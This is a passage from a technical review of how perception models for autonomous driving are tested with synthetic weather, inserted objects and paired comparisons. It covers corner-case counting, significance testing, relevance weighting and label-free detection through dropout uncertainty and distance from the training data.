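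The table gives the number of reported errors for several values of $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$.

| λ | Simple, ε = 0.01 | Simple, ε = 0.03 | Simple, ε = 0.05 | Fog | Rain | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 1,396 | 2,414 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

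The headline figure of 6,339 erroneous behaviours is the total for $\lambda = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, but nothing in the method makes 5 the right value for $\lambda$. With the same networks, images and filter, the total would have been 39,690 for $\lambda = 1$ and 3,464 for $\lambda = 10$.

The Rambo network accounts for most of the total, with 4,112 errors in fog alone. Its input is the differences between three consecutive images. Fog shrinks those differences, so thousands of the reported errors may have the same cause. That would explain why Rambo did so much worse in fog than Chauffeur (201 errors) and Epoch (135).

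Tian and colleagues then looked through the reported errors and found that the steering was safe in 130 of them, about 2%. The share was 8% for the simple alterations and under 1% for fog. They call this check subjective, and they were reviewing their own tool. Still, most of the reported errors were large. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the flagged copies, compared with 0.035 on the matching originals.

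### Generated snow and rain

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed picture, and its rain like lines drawn over a dry one. They argued that when a network fails on such an image, it is hard to know whether the network or the test is at fault. Their tool, DeepRoad, turns a sunny frame into a snowy or rainy one using a GAN trained on sunny driving images and on 1,000 frames each of snow and heavy rain from YouTube videos. A driving network then predicts a steering angle for both frames. DeepRoad counts the pair as an inconsistency if the angles differ by more than a set limit, so the comparison needs no labels.

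| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Chauffeur's counts fall steeply as the limit rises, as expected if its errors vary in size. Autumn's count in rain stays at 5,279, so all of those angles changed by more than 40 degrees. That looks more like the result of unusable input than thousands of separate weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. The GAN alters each frame separately, so any flicker between frames would register as motion.

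Rwightman is the most consistent of the three, although Autumn and Chauffeur both ranked above it in the competition. Consistency alone is weak evidence of quality, because a network that always steered straight would produce no inconsistencies in any weather.

### Inserting objects to test detectors

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) applies metamorphic testing to models that output bounding boxes. Its tool, MetaOD, cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another, where it doesn't overlap anything the detector has already found. The detector should still find everything it found before. MetaOD leaves the pasted object out of the comparison because bad blending, rather than a flaw in the detector, could make it hard to detect.

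MetaOD treats the detections in the original image as ground truth, computes mAP for the detections in the altered copy, and counts any score below 100% as a failure. A single lost object is enough to flag the image, but small shifts in the boxes pass because mAP accepts a match at an IoU of, say, 0.5. Requiring identical coordinates would flag nearly every image, since boxes shift slightly from one image to the next.

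Across eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, MetaOD flagged 38,345 of 292,206 altered images, or 13%. Wang's team checked about 800 images by hand. In every failure they found, the detector had missed an object or reported one that wasn't there, never assigned a wrong class or misplaced a box. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after MetaOD added another vehicle.

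The images in the main test came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the 13% is not an estimate for driving. The flagged images are also not independent, because they all derive from 500 backgrounds and MetaOD looks for positions where inserting an object causes a failure. In a pilot test, pasting the object close to an existing one caused 2,529 failures, compared with 1,454 for random positions. Whenever an insertion caused a failure, the tool also moved the object towards the centre of the scene and kept the new images that still failed. These extra images make up about a quarter of the total.

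*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) uses a stricter relation for detectors that combine laser scans from several vehicles. The detector must keep its previously correct detections, detect any inserted object, and stop reporting any deleted object.

Deleting an object also shows whether a correct detection depended on it. A separate team, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), replaced the background in some copies of an image and erased the object in others (*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*). The output should stay the same with a new background and change when the object is erased. They combined the two results into a score from 0 to 1. Depending on the detector and dataset, between 8.5% and 29.1% of well-placed detections scored 0.5 or less, which suggests that the surroundings contributed much of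 the evidence. However, some of the new backgrounds were plain grey, so the detectors may also have reacted to images unlike any photograph.

### Objects that nobody could see

If added fog completely hides a pedestrian, the label from the original image still includes her, so the model's output counts as a miss even though it was right not to detect her. The case still matters for driving, because the car should slow down in such fog, but it doesn't reveal a weakness in the model.

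Hu and colleagues measured how far an alteration can go before people fail too. About 2,000 participants saw photographs for a fifth of a second and had to say whether each contained a car. The photographs were either unaltered or changed in one of eight ways, including frost, blur, contrast and brightness. The strength setting of an alteration is a poor guide to visibility, because brightening helps in a dark picture and hurts in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore used a measure of visual change,

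$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original picture's information survives. Alterations that people can't notice, or that improve the picture, get a value of 0. The limit for each alteration is the value at which human performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For frost it was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for giving the same answer as before. Below the limit, a classifier has no excuse for doing worse than on the originals.

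These limits apply only to the kind of image on which people set them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, both limits for frost were 0.61. The limits also describe the image as a whole, so a street scene can stay well below them while a pedestrian 80 metres away vanishes. Driving tests therefore need a check for each object.

For synthetic fog, the formula provides a first check. With $\beta = 0.06$, a difference of 40 grey levels between coat and wall shrinks to less than one level beyond

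$$d = \frac{\ln 40}{0.06} \approx 61 \text{ metres}$$

A tester can exclude objects beyond that distance without human review. People would lose sight of the pedestrian at a shorter distance, so a person still needs to check objects just inside the limit.

### Labels that no longer fit

An altered image can be clear but no longer match its label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task, even if the image looks unrealistic or the label differs from the original. In the study, 220 people judged images from five test generators. For photographs of house numbers, only 38% of the valid images, on average, still showed the original digit. One generator produced convincing house numbers, but only 9% of them kept their digit. The classifier disagreed with the original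 label on the other 91%, but this doesn't show that the classifier was wrong, because that label no longer described the image.

Riccio and Tonella's review procedure would suit driving images too. Two people independently chose a class for each image from a list that included "none of these", and the survey contained an easy question to catch careless answers. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed, which for some generators meant almost a third of the house-number images. For street scenes, reviewers could name the object inside each label's outline without seeing the model's output.

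Automatic checks take less effort than asking people. Riccio and Tonella tried two that flag images unlike the training data, and their results matched people's judgements 78% of the time. Both checks rejected many handwritten digits that people could read easily, because the background was no longer pure black. On complex photographs, they accepted everything, including jumbles that people could not recognise as any object. Similar mistakes could affect tests that use unusual weather.

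Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, built a check for driving images. A segmentation network marks the road in the original and in the edited copy, and the program discards the copy if the two road areas are too dissimilar. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
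|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejects | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report the three wrongly accepted pairs as 3% of the total, but they are 13% of the 23 pairs that people found invalid. The check also rejected a quarter of the valid pairs, perhaps including some of the hardest, since weather that causes errors in a driving model can also cause them in the segmentation network. It examines only the road, so it accepts an edit that erases a pedestrian on the pavement.

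Augmentation can also change the right answer without moving any objects. Baresi and colleagues left snow out of their steering tests because a slippery road may call for a different angle. DeepRoad's snow counts don't account for this. Object detectors don't have this problem because snow doesn't change the correct label for a parked car.

Even an explicit rule can flag a reasonable driving decision as a failure. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, used language models to turn traffic rules into relations, for example that a car approaching an intersection should slow down once an edit adds a red light. They asked 15 licensed drivers to judge the results of 118 tests. The drivers found the car's behaviour reasonable in about a third of the cases that the relations had flagged. In one of these, the car kept its speed after the edit added snow, and the drivers thought the road was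 safe enough. The drivers often disagreed with each other, so their judgments are a rough standard.

### Errors that were there before

Checking the relation between a model's outputs on the original and augmented images can miss errors when both outputs are wrong, and can also flag a correct output as a failure. For example, if a detector mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian in the original image but correctly ignores it in a darker copy, MetaOD would count the missing "pedestrian" as a failure because it treats the original output as correct.

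| Original output | Augmented output | Augmented output matches label | Outputs match each other | Corner case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | no | no | new |
| wrong | right | yes | no | resolved |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | no | yes | persistent |
| wrong | wrong in another way | no | no | persistent |

Neither comparison alone isolates the new corner cases in the first row. Checking only the augmented output against the label, as DeepTest does, also flags persistent corner cases. Comparing only the two outputs also flags resolved corner cases and some persistent ones. The remedy is to check the original output against the label first and continue only with objects the model handled correctly. Without labels, a reviewer can inspect the original output for each flagged pair. This takes far less work than labelling the whole dataset but misses errors that are the same in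 both images.

### Errors caused by the editing

The last possibility is that the object is visible, the label fits and the original output was right, but the model fails because of a seam, a blur or a strange texture that no camera would record. Baresi and colleagues offer some evidence of this. They compared ways of changing the scenery and weather in a driving simulator. One method repainted the entire image from a written instruction. Another, called inpainting, kept the road pixels and repainted the rest. People rated the first method less realistic. In the three conditions furthest from the training data (dust storm, forest and night), DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, left the road or crashed 74 times with the first method and 10 times with the second.

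The conditions had the same names, so much of the difference came from the editing method. Baresi and colleagues give two likely reasons. The less realistic images may have misled the network, and they were also further from its training data. If the first reason is right, many of the 74 failures would be artefacts. The second is compatible with real weaknesses, and the counts don't show how much each reason contributed.

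Measures of naturalness can miss such problems. Wang compared the edges in each altered image with those in its original and found an overlap of about 98 to 99%. Since MetaOD changes only the small area around the pasted object, the overlap will almost always be high, even when the seam is obvious.

Liang and colleagues checked their edited tests automatically before running them. A language model compared the road type before and after the edit, and another check looked for the requested change in the image. Only 41% of the edited tests from Germany and 48% of those from California passed. Most of the others failed because the editor had not made the change visible. Some accepted tests still had defects. In one, the editor had removed trees to make room for pedestrians, and in another, the drivers complained that the video was blurry and unnaturally smooth.

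A control image can catch many of these errors. The tester runs the original through the same editor with an instruction that should change nothing, such as "clear day" for a picture taken on a clear day, and tests the model on the result. If the model misses the pedestrian there too, the editor caused the failure, not the fog. For inserted objects, the tester can cut out a parked car and paste it back in the same place, which leaves a seam but adds no object. A failure that appears only in the foggy version is better evidence that the model fails in fog, but the fog edit may add its own artefacts, and ruling those out requires photographs of real fog.

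## Counting new corner cases by comparing each image with its original

To count new corner cases, a tester needs to decide whether the detector handled each labelled object correctly in both the original image and its augmented version. A predicted box can have the wrong class, the wrong position, or both.

### When a detection counts as correct

Heidecker and colleagues sort the detections of an instance segmentation model by their class and by their IoU with the labelled object.

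| | IoU above 0.5 | IoU from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right class | true positive | localization corner case |
| Wrong class | classification corner case | localization and classification corner case |

A detection with an IoU below 0.1 counts as a false positive, as does a duplicate, which is an extra box around an object that already has a better one. The Hungarian algorithm pairs detections with labels one to one, choosing the combination with the best overall match.

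They designed these categories for use without labels, when the output doesn't show which objects the model missed. With labels, any object without a detection counts as a miss, and misses are too common to leave out. The part of NuImages, a set of driving images, that they used for testing has 136,074 labelled objects. One version of their model missed 58,349 of them, compared with 17,804 that it misplaced, misclassified or both. A better version, which combined ten passes over each image, still missed 18,542, compared with 17,223 in the other three categories.

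*A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (Tülleners, Moers and colleagues, 2023) starts from the labels for this reason. Experts first list situations they expect to be hard, such as oncoming headlights at night or traffic cones on the road. A program then finds the matching objects in a labelled dataset, and the ones a detector misses are that detector's actual corner cases.

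For a paired count, an object counts as correctly detected if a detection has the right class and an IoU with the object above 0.5, and as wrong otherwise. The tester also has to choose a confidence threshold and ignore detections below it. mAP doesn't require this choice because it is computed across all confidence levels. The tester should set the threshold before seeing the results and use the same one for both images.

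Semantic segmentation models don't separate individual objects in their output, but some datasets, such as Cityscapes, label them individually. One workable rule is to count a labelled object as correct if the model gives the right class to more than half of its pixels.

### Following an object from one image to the other

The tester numbers every labelled object and matches the detections in each image to the labels, using moved labels for the augmented copy if the pixels have moved. The tester then uses the numbers to compare each object's result in the original with its result in the copy. Matching the two sets of detections directly would fail in the most important case, when added fog causes the detector to miss an object and output no box for it. The tester excludes objects from the count for both images if they have left the frame or a person can no longer see them in the copy.

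Crowded scenes can produce changes that aren't real. Suppose the detector outputs only two boxes for the three parked cars, and one overlaps both the second and third cars. If that box moves by a few pixels, it may match the third car instead of the second. The count then gains one new and one resolved corner case, although the output has hardly changed.

The category of each error is worth recording along with the verdict. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, do something similar for image classifiers by splitting persistent errors according to whether the wrong answer stayed the same. If a detector misses a pedestrian in clear weather and reports the same pedestrian as a cyclist in fog, the corner case is persistent but the error has changed.

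False alarms need a separate count, because no labelled object corresponds to them. A false alarm in the augmented copy is new if no false alarm of the same class overlaps it in the original, and the natural unit is new false alarms per image. Some of these will be real objects that the dataset's labels missed. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that re-annotating four datasets reduced the share of unlabelled objects by between 50% (Pascal VOC, everyday photographs) and 72% (KITTI, a driving dataset). Cityscapes, another of the four, also had gaps. A person should therefore check a sample of the new false alarms before treating them as model errors.

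### A worked count

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 labelled objects, the model gets 1,500 wrong in the original images. Adding fog changes whether the model is correct on 950 objects.

| | Correct in fog | Wrong in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original | 7,600 | 900 (new) |
| Wrong in the original | 50 (resolved) | 1,450 (persistent) |

The new-corner-case rate is the share of originally correct objects that the model now gets wrong:

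$$\frac{\text{new}}{\text{new} + \text{correct in both}} = \frac{900}{8{,}500} \approx 10.6\%$$

The denominator excludes the 1,500 objects the model got wrong in the original images, because they cannot become new failures. Dividing by all 10,000 objects would favour bad models. A model that got only 2,000 objects right in the original images would have a new-failure rate of at most 20%, even if it got all 2,000 wrong after augmentation.

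The next table also includes a brightness change and an alteration too small to notice, such as adding 1 to every pixel value. The net change in total failures is the number of new corner cases minus the number of resolved ones.

| Alteration | New | Resolved | Persistent | Correct in both | New-corner-case rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 900 | 50 | 1,450 | 7,600 | 10.6% | 850 |
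| Brightness | 300 | 250 | 1,250 | 8,200 | 3.5% | 50 |
| Negligible | 240 | 240 | 1,260 | 8,260 | 2.8% | 0 |

After the brightness change, the model fails on 300 objects that it handled correctly before. The change looks almost harmless when judged by total failures, which rise only from 1,500 to 1,550, a sixth of the number of new failures.

### Flicker

Most of those 300 failures may have little to do with brightness, because even the negligible alteration produces 240. Some objects are always close to a threshold. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian detected at 0.51 counts as found, and almost any change to the image can lower the score to 0.49. Other objects cross the threshold in the opposite direction. The failure rate under the negligible alteration is therefore the baseline for the test. The brightness rate is only 0.7 percentage points above that baseline, while the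 fog rate is almost 8 points above it.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, ran a control of this kind on laser scans. Their detector combines scans from two roadside units to find vehicles. They deleted points outside the labelled objects, in the directions where bad weather usually thins out the scan. The detector lost 72 of its 326 correct detections and gained 18. When they deleted the same number of surrounding points at random, it lost 10 to 18 detections and gained 10 to 19, depending on the random draw, so the weather pattern caused most of the 72 losses. The result was less clear with another detector on three public recordings. On one of them, the detector lost 36 detections with random deletion and only 23 with the weather pattern.

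A similar balance appears outside driving in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, mild alterations turned 1.8% of all answers from right to wrong, and strong ones turned 6.3%. The share that went from wrong to right stayed between 1.1% and 1.8%, so the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out under mild alterations.

Resolved corner cases are thus weak evidence that an alteration helps. In the invented example, brightening resolves 250 failures and the negligible alteration resolves 240, so almost none of the 250 can be credited to brightness, although brightening a dusk image may make a pedestrian easier to find. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger alterations moved some wrong answers closer to the right one but did more damage to answers that had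 been right. The paper attributes this to unstable predictions rather than correction.

### Testing for significance

McNemar's test, a standard method for matched results, uses only the objects whose verdict changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{new} - \text{resolved})^2}{\text{new} + \text{resolved}}$$

If an alteration had no systematic effect, each changed object would be equally likely to be a new corner case or a resolved one, and the value would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests. Fog gives 850²/950, or about 760. Brightness gives 50²/550, or about 4.5, which is barely significant. The negligible alteration gives 0.

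The test shows whether an alteration causes more failures than it resolves, but not whether it causes new ones, which is why the result was zero despite 240 new failures. To find out whether brightness causes more new corner cases than flicker, the tester can apply the same formula to the two altered copies. Suppose that of the 8,500 originally correct objects, 180 fail in both copies, 120 fail only in the brightened copy and 60 fail only in the copy with flicker. The result is (120 − 60)²/(120 + 60) = 20, so brightness does cause more new corner cases than flicker, though the difference is small.

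All of this assumes that the objects are independent, which is rarely true of driving data. nuScenes, the dataset Tülleners and colleagues searched, consists of 20-second scenes labeled twice a second, so a car that stays in view can be counted about 40 times. Suppose the 10,000 objects were really 1,000, each in ten nearly identical frames. The brightness change would then have caused 30 independent failures and resolved 25, and the test value would fall from 4.5 to 0.45. Different objects in the same scene are not independent either, because they share the light, the camera and any mistake the program made in adding the fog.

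The remedy is to resample whole scenes. A program draws as many scenes as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so some scenes appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the new-corner-case rate for this draw, then repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. The same draws can also give an interval for the difference in rates between two alterations.

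Another of Ma and colleagues' experiments shows how much this matters. They added simulated fog to 16 recorded scenes but left the laser points on the vehicles unchanged, and the detector lost 5,774 of 22,642 correct detections, or 25.5%. If the detections were independent, the standard error of that rate would be 0.3 percentage points. But the rate ranged from 11% in one scene to 53% in another, and a standard error based on the differences between scenes is about 3.6 points. The 22,642 detections therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 150 independent ones would. The 3.6-point figure is itself rough because it is based on only 16 scenes.

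### One vehicle, 25 failures

Those 5,774 failures involved only 232 vehicles, an average of about 25 per vehicle. In simulated snow, 10,092 failures came from 243 vehicles. Anyone who reports such a count should also give the number of distinct objects and scenes.

Counting each object once requires a rule for when it has failed. If a single bad frame is enough, objects that stay in view longer are more likely to fail, and flicker alone will eventually make most of them count as failures. A better measure is the share of frames in which each object newly fails, averaged over objects. Alternatively, the tester can count only failures that last several frames in a row. These are also more serious on the road, because a tracker can usually bridge a one-frame gap.

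Grouping failures by cause takes more work. The recorded error categories and the object's size, distance and contrast with its background suggest which failures share a cause, but an experiment has to confirm it. For example, Ma and colleagues changed either the points on the vehicles or the points around them, and counted the detections lost in each case.

| Simulated weather | Only the vehicles changed | Only the surroundings changed | Both changed |
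|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 9,703 | 5,774 | 14,717 |
| Snow | 4,739 | 10,092 | 14,889 |

Fog and snow caused almost the same number of lost detections overall, but more of the losses in fog came from changes to the vehicles, and more of those in snow came from changes to their surroundings. The columns don't add up because some vehicles were lost under either change alone, and 1,733 of the losses in fog occurred only when both parts changed.

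Ma and colleagues examined the 72 detections lost in the roadside scans to find where the surroundings had their effect. They kept the altered scans but restored the network's internal values near the labelled objects to those from before the alteration, at the step just before the network combines the two viewpoints. This recovered 71 of the 72 detections, while restoring equally large areas elsewhere recovered none. Nearly all of these failures therefore depended on changed values around the objects, which is a good reason to treat them as one group.

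With camera images, a tester can run a simpler test by pasting the clear pixels from the original back inside a pedestrian's outline and running the model again. If the model now detects the pedestrian, the fog on the pedestrian caused the failure. The pasted patch has a visible edge that could affect detection, so this test needs a control too. After grouping the failures, the tester can check whether a cause is new by looking for it among the 1,500 failures on the original images.

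### Weighting failures by relevance

Each failure has counted equally so far, whether the model missed a child ten metres ahead or a van 200 metres away. For segmentation, Breitenstein and colleagues build relevance into the IoU by multiplying every wrong pixel $i$ by a weight $w(i)$:

$$\text{IoU}_w = \frac{\sum_i TP(i)}{\sum_i TP(i) + \sum_i w(i)\,\big(FP(i) + FN(i)\big)}$$

The pedestrian in the first section, with 700 true-positive and 500 wrong pixels, had an IoU of 0.58. A weight of 2 on every wrong pixel makes those 500 pixels count as 1,000, which lowers the score to 700/1,700, or about 0.41. A weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.74.

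The weight combines five criteria:

- how many pedestrians and riders are nearby
- how uncertain the model is
- how unusual the predicted class is at that position in the image
- how soon the car would reach the spot at 50 km/h
- how costly the confusion could be, with a person labelled as road among the worst

To test the measure, Breitenstein and colleagues relabeled part of a person as "road" in a model's output. The image's mIoU was 60.67%, close to the single-image average of 61.47%, so it didn't reveal the error. The weighted score was lower, at 56.03%.

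Several of these criteria depend on the model's output, so adding fog to an image changes the weights, and the same error can count differently in the two images. The uncertainty criterion also gives a low weight to confident errors, which may be the most dangerous. It is safer to set the weights from the labels and the original image and use the same weights for both images.

The same idea works for counts of objects. The weighted rate is the total weight of the new corner cases divided by the total weight of all originally correct objects. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,500 correct objects in the invented example are close to the car and have a weight of 4, while the remaining 7,500 have a weight of 0.6. Fog causes 20 failures among the close objects and 880 among the rest. Brightness causes 100 failures among the close objects and 200 among the rest.

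| Alteration | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Brightness | 3.5% | 6.1% |

Fog caused three times as many failures as brightness, but after weighting the two are almost level. If distant objects had a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6, brightness would rank as worse than fog. Because the ranking can depend on the choice of weight, the unweighted counts belong next to the weighted ones.

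### What mAP and mIoU hide

Driving studies rarely publish paired counts. Ma and colleagues do, but for laser scans. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with several levels of fog, is more typical in reporting overall scores for each level. For a detector trained on clear images, mAP@50 was 0.69 in clear weather, 0.56 in light fog and 0.27 in dense fog. Recall was 0.62, 0.56 and 0.25, respectively.

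Separate totals like these give only a range for the number of new failures. If a model gets $a$ of $n$ objects right in the originals and $b$ right in the copies, the number right in both lies between $\max(0, a+b-n)$ and $\min(a, b)$, as Wei and colleagues note. In the invented brightness example, where 8,500 and 8,450 of 10,000 objects are right, the totals alone allow anywhere from 50 to 1,550 new corner cases.

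The same calculation works for *FogDrive* if its recall figures are simple shares of the same objects. That would mean the detector lost between 10% and 71% of the objects it had found in clear weather when the fog was light, and at least 59% when it was dense. A large drop in recall therefore guarantees many new failures, but a small drop is consistent with either few or many.

mAP can even rise while a model loses objects, because it also depends on false alarms and on how the detections rank by confidence. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, deleting surrounding points raised average precision from 43.5% to 46.5%. The detector had nevertheless lost 19 of its 141 correct detections and gained 20 others. The same can happen with mIoU. If a nearby pedestrian's mask gains 300 correct pixels and a distant pedestrian of 200 pixels vanishes, the score for the class goes up.

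To count new corner cases, a paired comparison must record whether each change in the model's output introduced an error or resolved one. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) compares 2,000 driving images with altered copies and reports how often the model's hazard judgement flips. This flip rate combines both kinds of change.

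Failure counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested about 50 augmentations on systems that return the stored images most similar to a query. They counted every returned image from the wrong category as a failure. With one model, a slight colour change called PCA jitter lowered the average failure count on CIFAR-10 from 585 to 572, so it appeared to have repaired some failures.

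However, the augmented tests returned twice as many images per query, because the database held both the originals and their altered copies. An alteration with no effect should therefore double the count. On images from the team's industrial partner, the same jitter doubled the count from 215.3 to 430.6. De Silva and colleagues warn that the raw counts are not comparable with the baseline, and they use odds ratios only to rank the augmentations. The lower count on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that the jitter made retrieval more reliable. Testing that would require using the same database and returning the same number of images for each original query and its altered copy.

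## Detecting corner cases without labels

Counting new corner cases requires labels for the original images, and most recorded driving images have none. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* that labelling one second of video for segmentation would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars at Google's list prices. Engineers can save much of this money by labelling only the images that a program picks out as probable model errors. The program can measure how much the network's output varies over repeated runs or how far an image lies from the training data, or it can record which parts of the network a set of images activates. All of these signals are indirect because the program has no correct answer to compare the output with.

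### Repeated runs with random units switched off

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Normally all units stay on once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) keeps switching units off during testing and runs the same image through the network many times, with slightly different outputs each time. The outputs should hardly differ for a pedestrian in plain view, but if a parked car hides half of her, some bounding boxes may enclose only the visible half and others the whole figure.

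Heidecker and colleagues used this spread to look for corner cases. They added dropout layers to Mask R-CNN, an instance segmentation network, gave each unit in those layers a 20% chance of switching off, and ran every image 10 or 100 times. With 100 runs, an image of four objects ideally yields 400 detections. A clustering algorithm groups the detections whose boxes lie close together, ideally into four clusters of 100, and the program then calculates several measures for each cluster:

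- the mean and standard deviation of the class scores, for the leading class and the runner-up
- the standard deviation of each edge of the box, divided by the size of the box
- the variation in the area of the masks
- the IoU between the average box and a box drawn around the average mask

Another measure is how well the boxes agree with each other. For a cluster of $N$ boxes $b_j$ with average box $\bar{b}$, it is

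$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{IoU}(b_j, \bar{b})$$

A value near 1 means the boxes almost coincide. The same calculation works for masks. In one picture of a truck, the masks agreed closely on the left side of the cab and varied most where the truck met its trailer.

Runs can produce similar boxes that are all wrong. In one example from NuImages, the boxes overlapped their average by 0.90, but the average box had an IoU of only 0.34 with the labelled object. The class scores did show some uncertainty, since the leading class averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.32. Across all detections in NuImages, the rank correlation between box agreement and true IoU was 0.50 with 100 runs, compared with 0.33 on COCO.

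Because each measure is weak alone, Heidecker and colleagues fed all of them to a classifier, which they call a decision function. It sorts detections into the five categories from the previous section: true positive, false positive, and corner cases of localization, classification or both. They tried five types of classifier, and a Gaussian process did best. The table gives its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, and the detections it had to sort. In the single-run version, the network had no dropout and kept the overlapping duplicate boxes that detectors normally delete, so there were still boxes to cluster.

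| NuImages (136,074 labelled objects) | One run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 106,133 | 180,557 | 197,743 |
| False positives | 28,408 | 63,025 | 76,434 |
| Missed objects | 58,349 | 18,542 | 14,765 |
| F1 score of the decision function | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Random guessing among five equally common categories would score 0.2, so the decision function works to some extent. It was worst at distinguishing badly placed boxes from false positives, partly because of how the categories are defined. A box with an IoU of 0.11 counts as a corner case, and one with 0.09 counts as a false positive. More runs lowered the score, probably because they added many detections of objects that don't exist. For COCO, the paper gives the same three F1 scores to two decimal places, which is hard to explain for two such different datasets and could be a copying error.

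Heidecker and colleagues divided the NuImages training data into quarters. They trained a model on the first quarter, used the decision function to select images from the next, added those to the training set, and repeated the process. The final model beat one trained on all the data while using about 6,000 fewer images. But the decision function found a corner case in almost every image, so it left out only about 10% of them. The selection may have contributed little to the improvement. Training another model on a random 90% of the images would have helped test this.

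The method's main weakness is that it cannot flag an object that the network misses in every run, because every measure describes a cluster of detections and such an object has none (third row of the table). Even with 100 runs, the network missed 11% of the labelled objects. Fog mostly causes misses, so a count based on uncertainty would leave out many of the failures it produces. Comparing the outputs for both images of a pair, as metamorphic tests do, would reveal objects that disappear in fog, but not those missed in both images.

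### Distance from the training data

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input that is nearly absent from the training data, and they turned that definition into a working test. Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring distance, since shifting a picture slightly changes nearly all of them. The test therefore uses the encoder, the part of a segmentation network that turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each map, or channel, responds to some kind of pattern at each position. Averaging channel $c$ over its height $H$ and width $W$ gives one number:

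$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} Z_{c,i,j}$$

The numbers for all the channels form a vector $z$ that describes the image as a whole. The program computes and stores this vector for every training image, and can then score a new image in two ways. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from the new vector to its 50th nearest neighbour among the stored ones. The other method fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the stored vectors and calculates the mixture's density at the new vector. A long distance or a low density marks an unusual image.

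Averaging over positions suits fog or darkness, which change the whole image, but it dilutes the signal from small objects. If an unfamiliar obstacle covers 1% of a feature map and raises the values there by 0.8, the average rises by only 0.008. For unknown objects, Schmidt and colleagues use a separate method that examines uncertainty pixel by pixel.

The results were measured with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three clear images have distances of 1, 2 and 3, and two foggy ones have 2.5 and 4. The foggy image has the greater distance in five of the six foggy-clear pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

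The next table shows how well four scores separated ordinary Cityscapes images from images in other collections. The first two scores use the features of U3HS, a convolutional segmentation network. The other two average pixel uncertainties, one from U3HS and one from Prior2Former (P2F), a transformer network. All the training images came from Cityscapes.

| AUROC in % | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, P2F |
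|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | 99.8 | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| A2D2 (small change of domain) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow, night) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 99.1 | 98.9 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 84.5 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

The near-perfect values may overstate how well the score detects unusual weather or scenery, because the Indian, A2D2 and ACDC images also differ from Cityscapes in place and camera, and the score may reflect any of these differences. Foggy Cityscapes isolates the effect of weather better because its images are Cityscapes photographs with added fog. Both distance scores did worst on that dataset.

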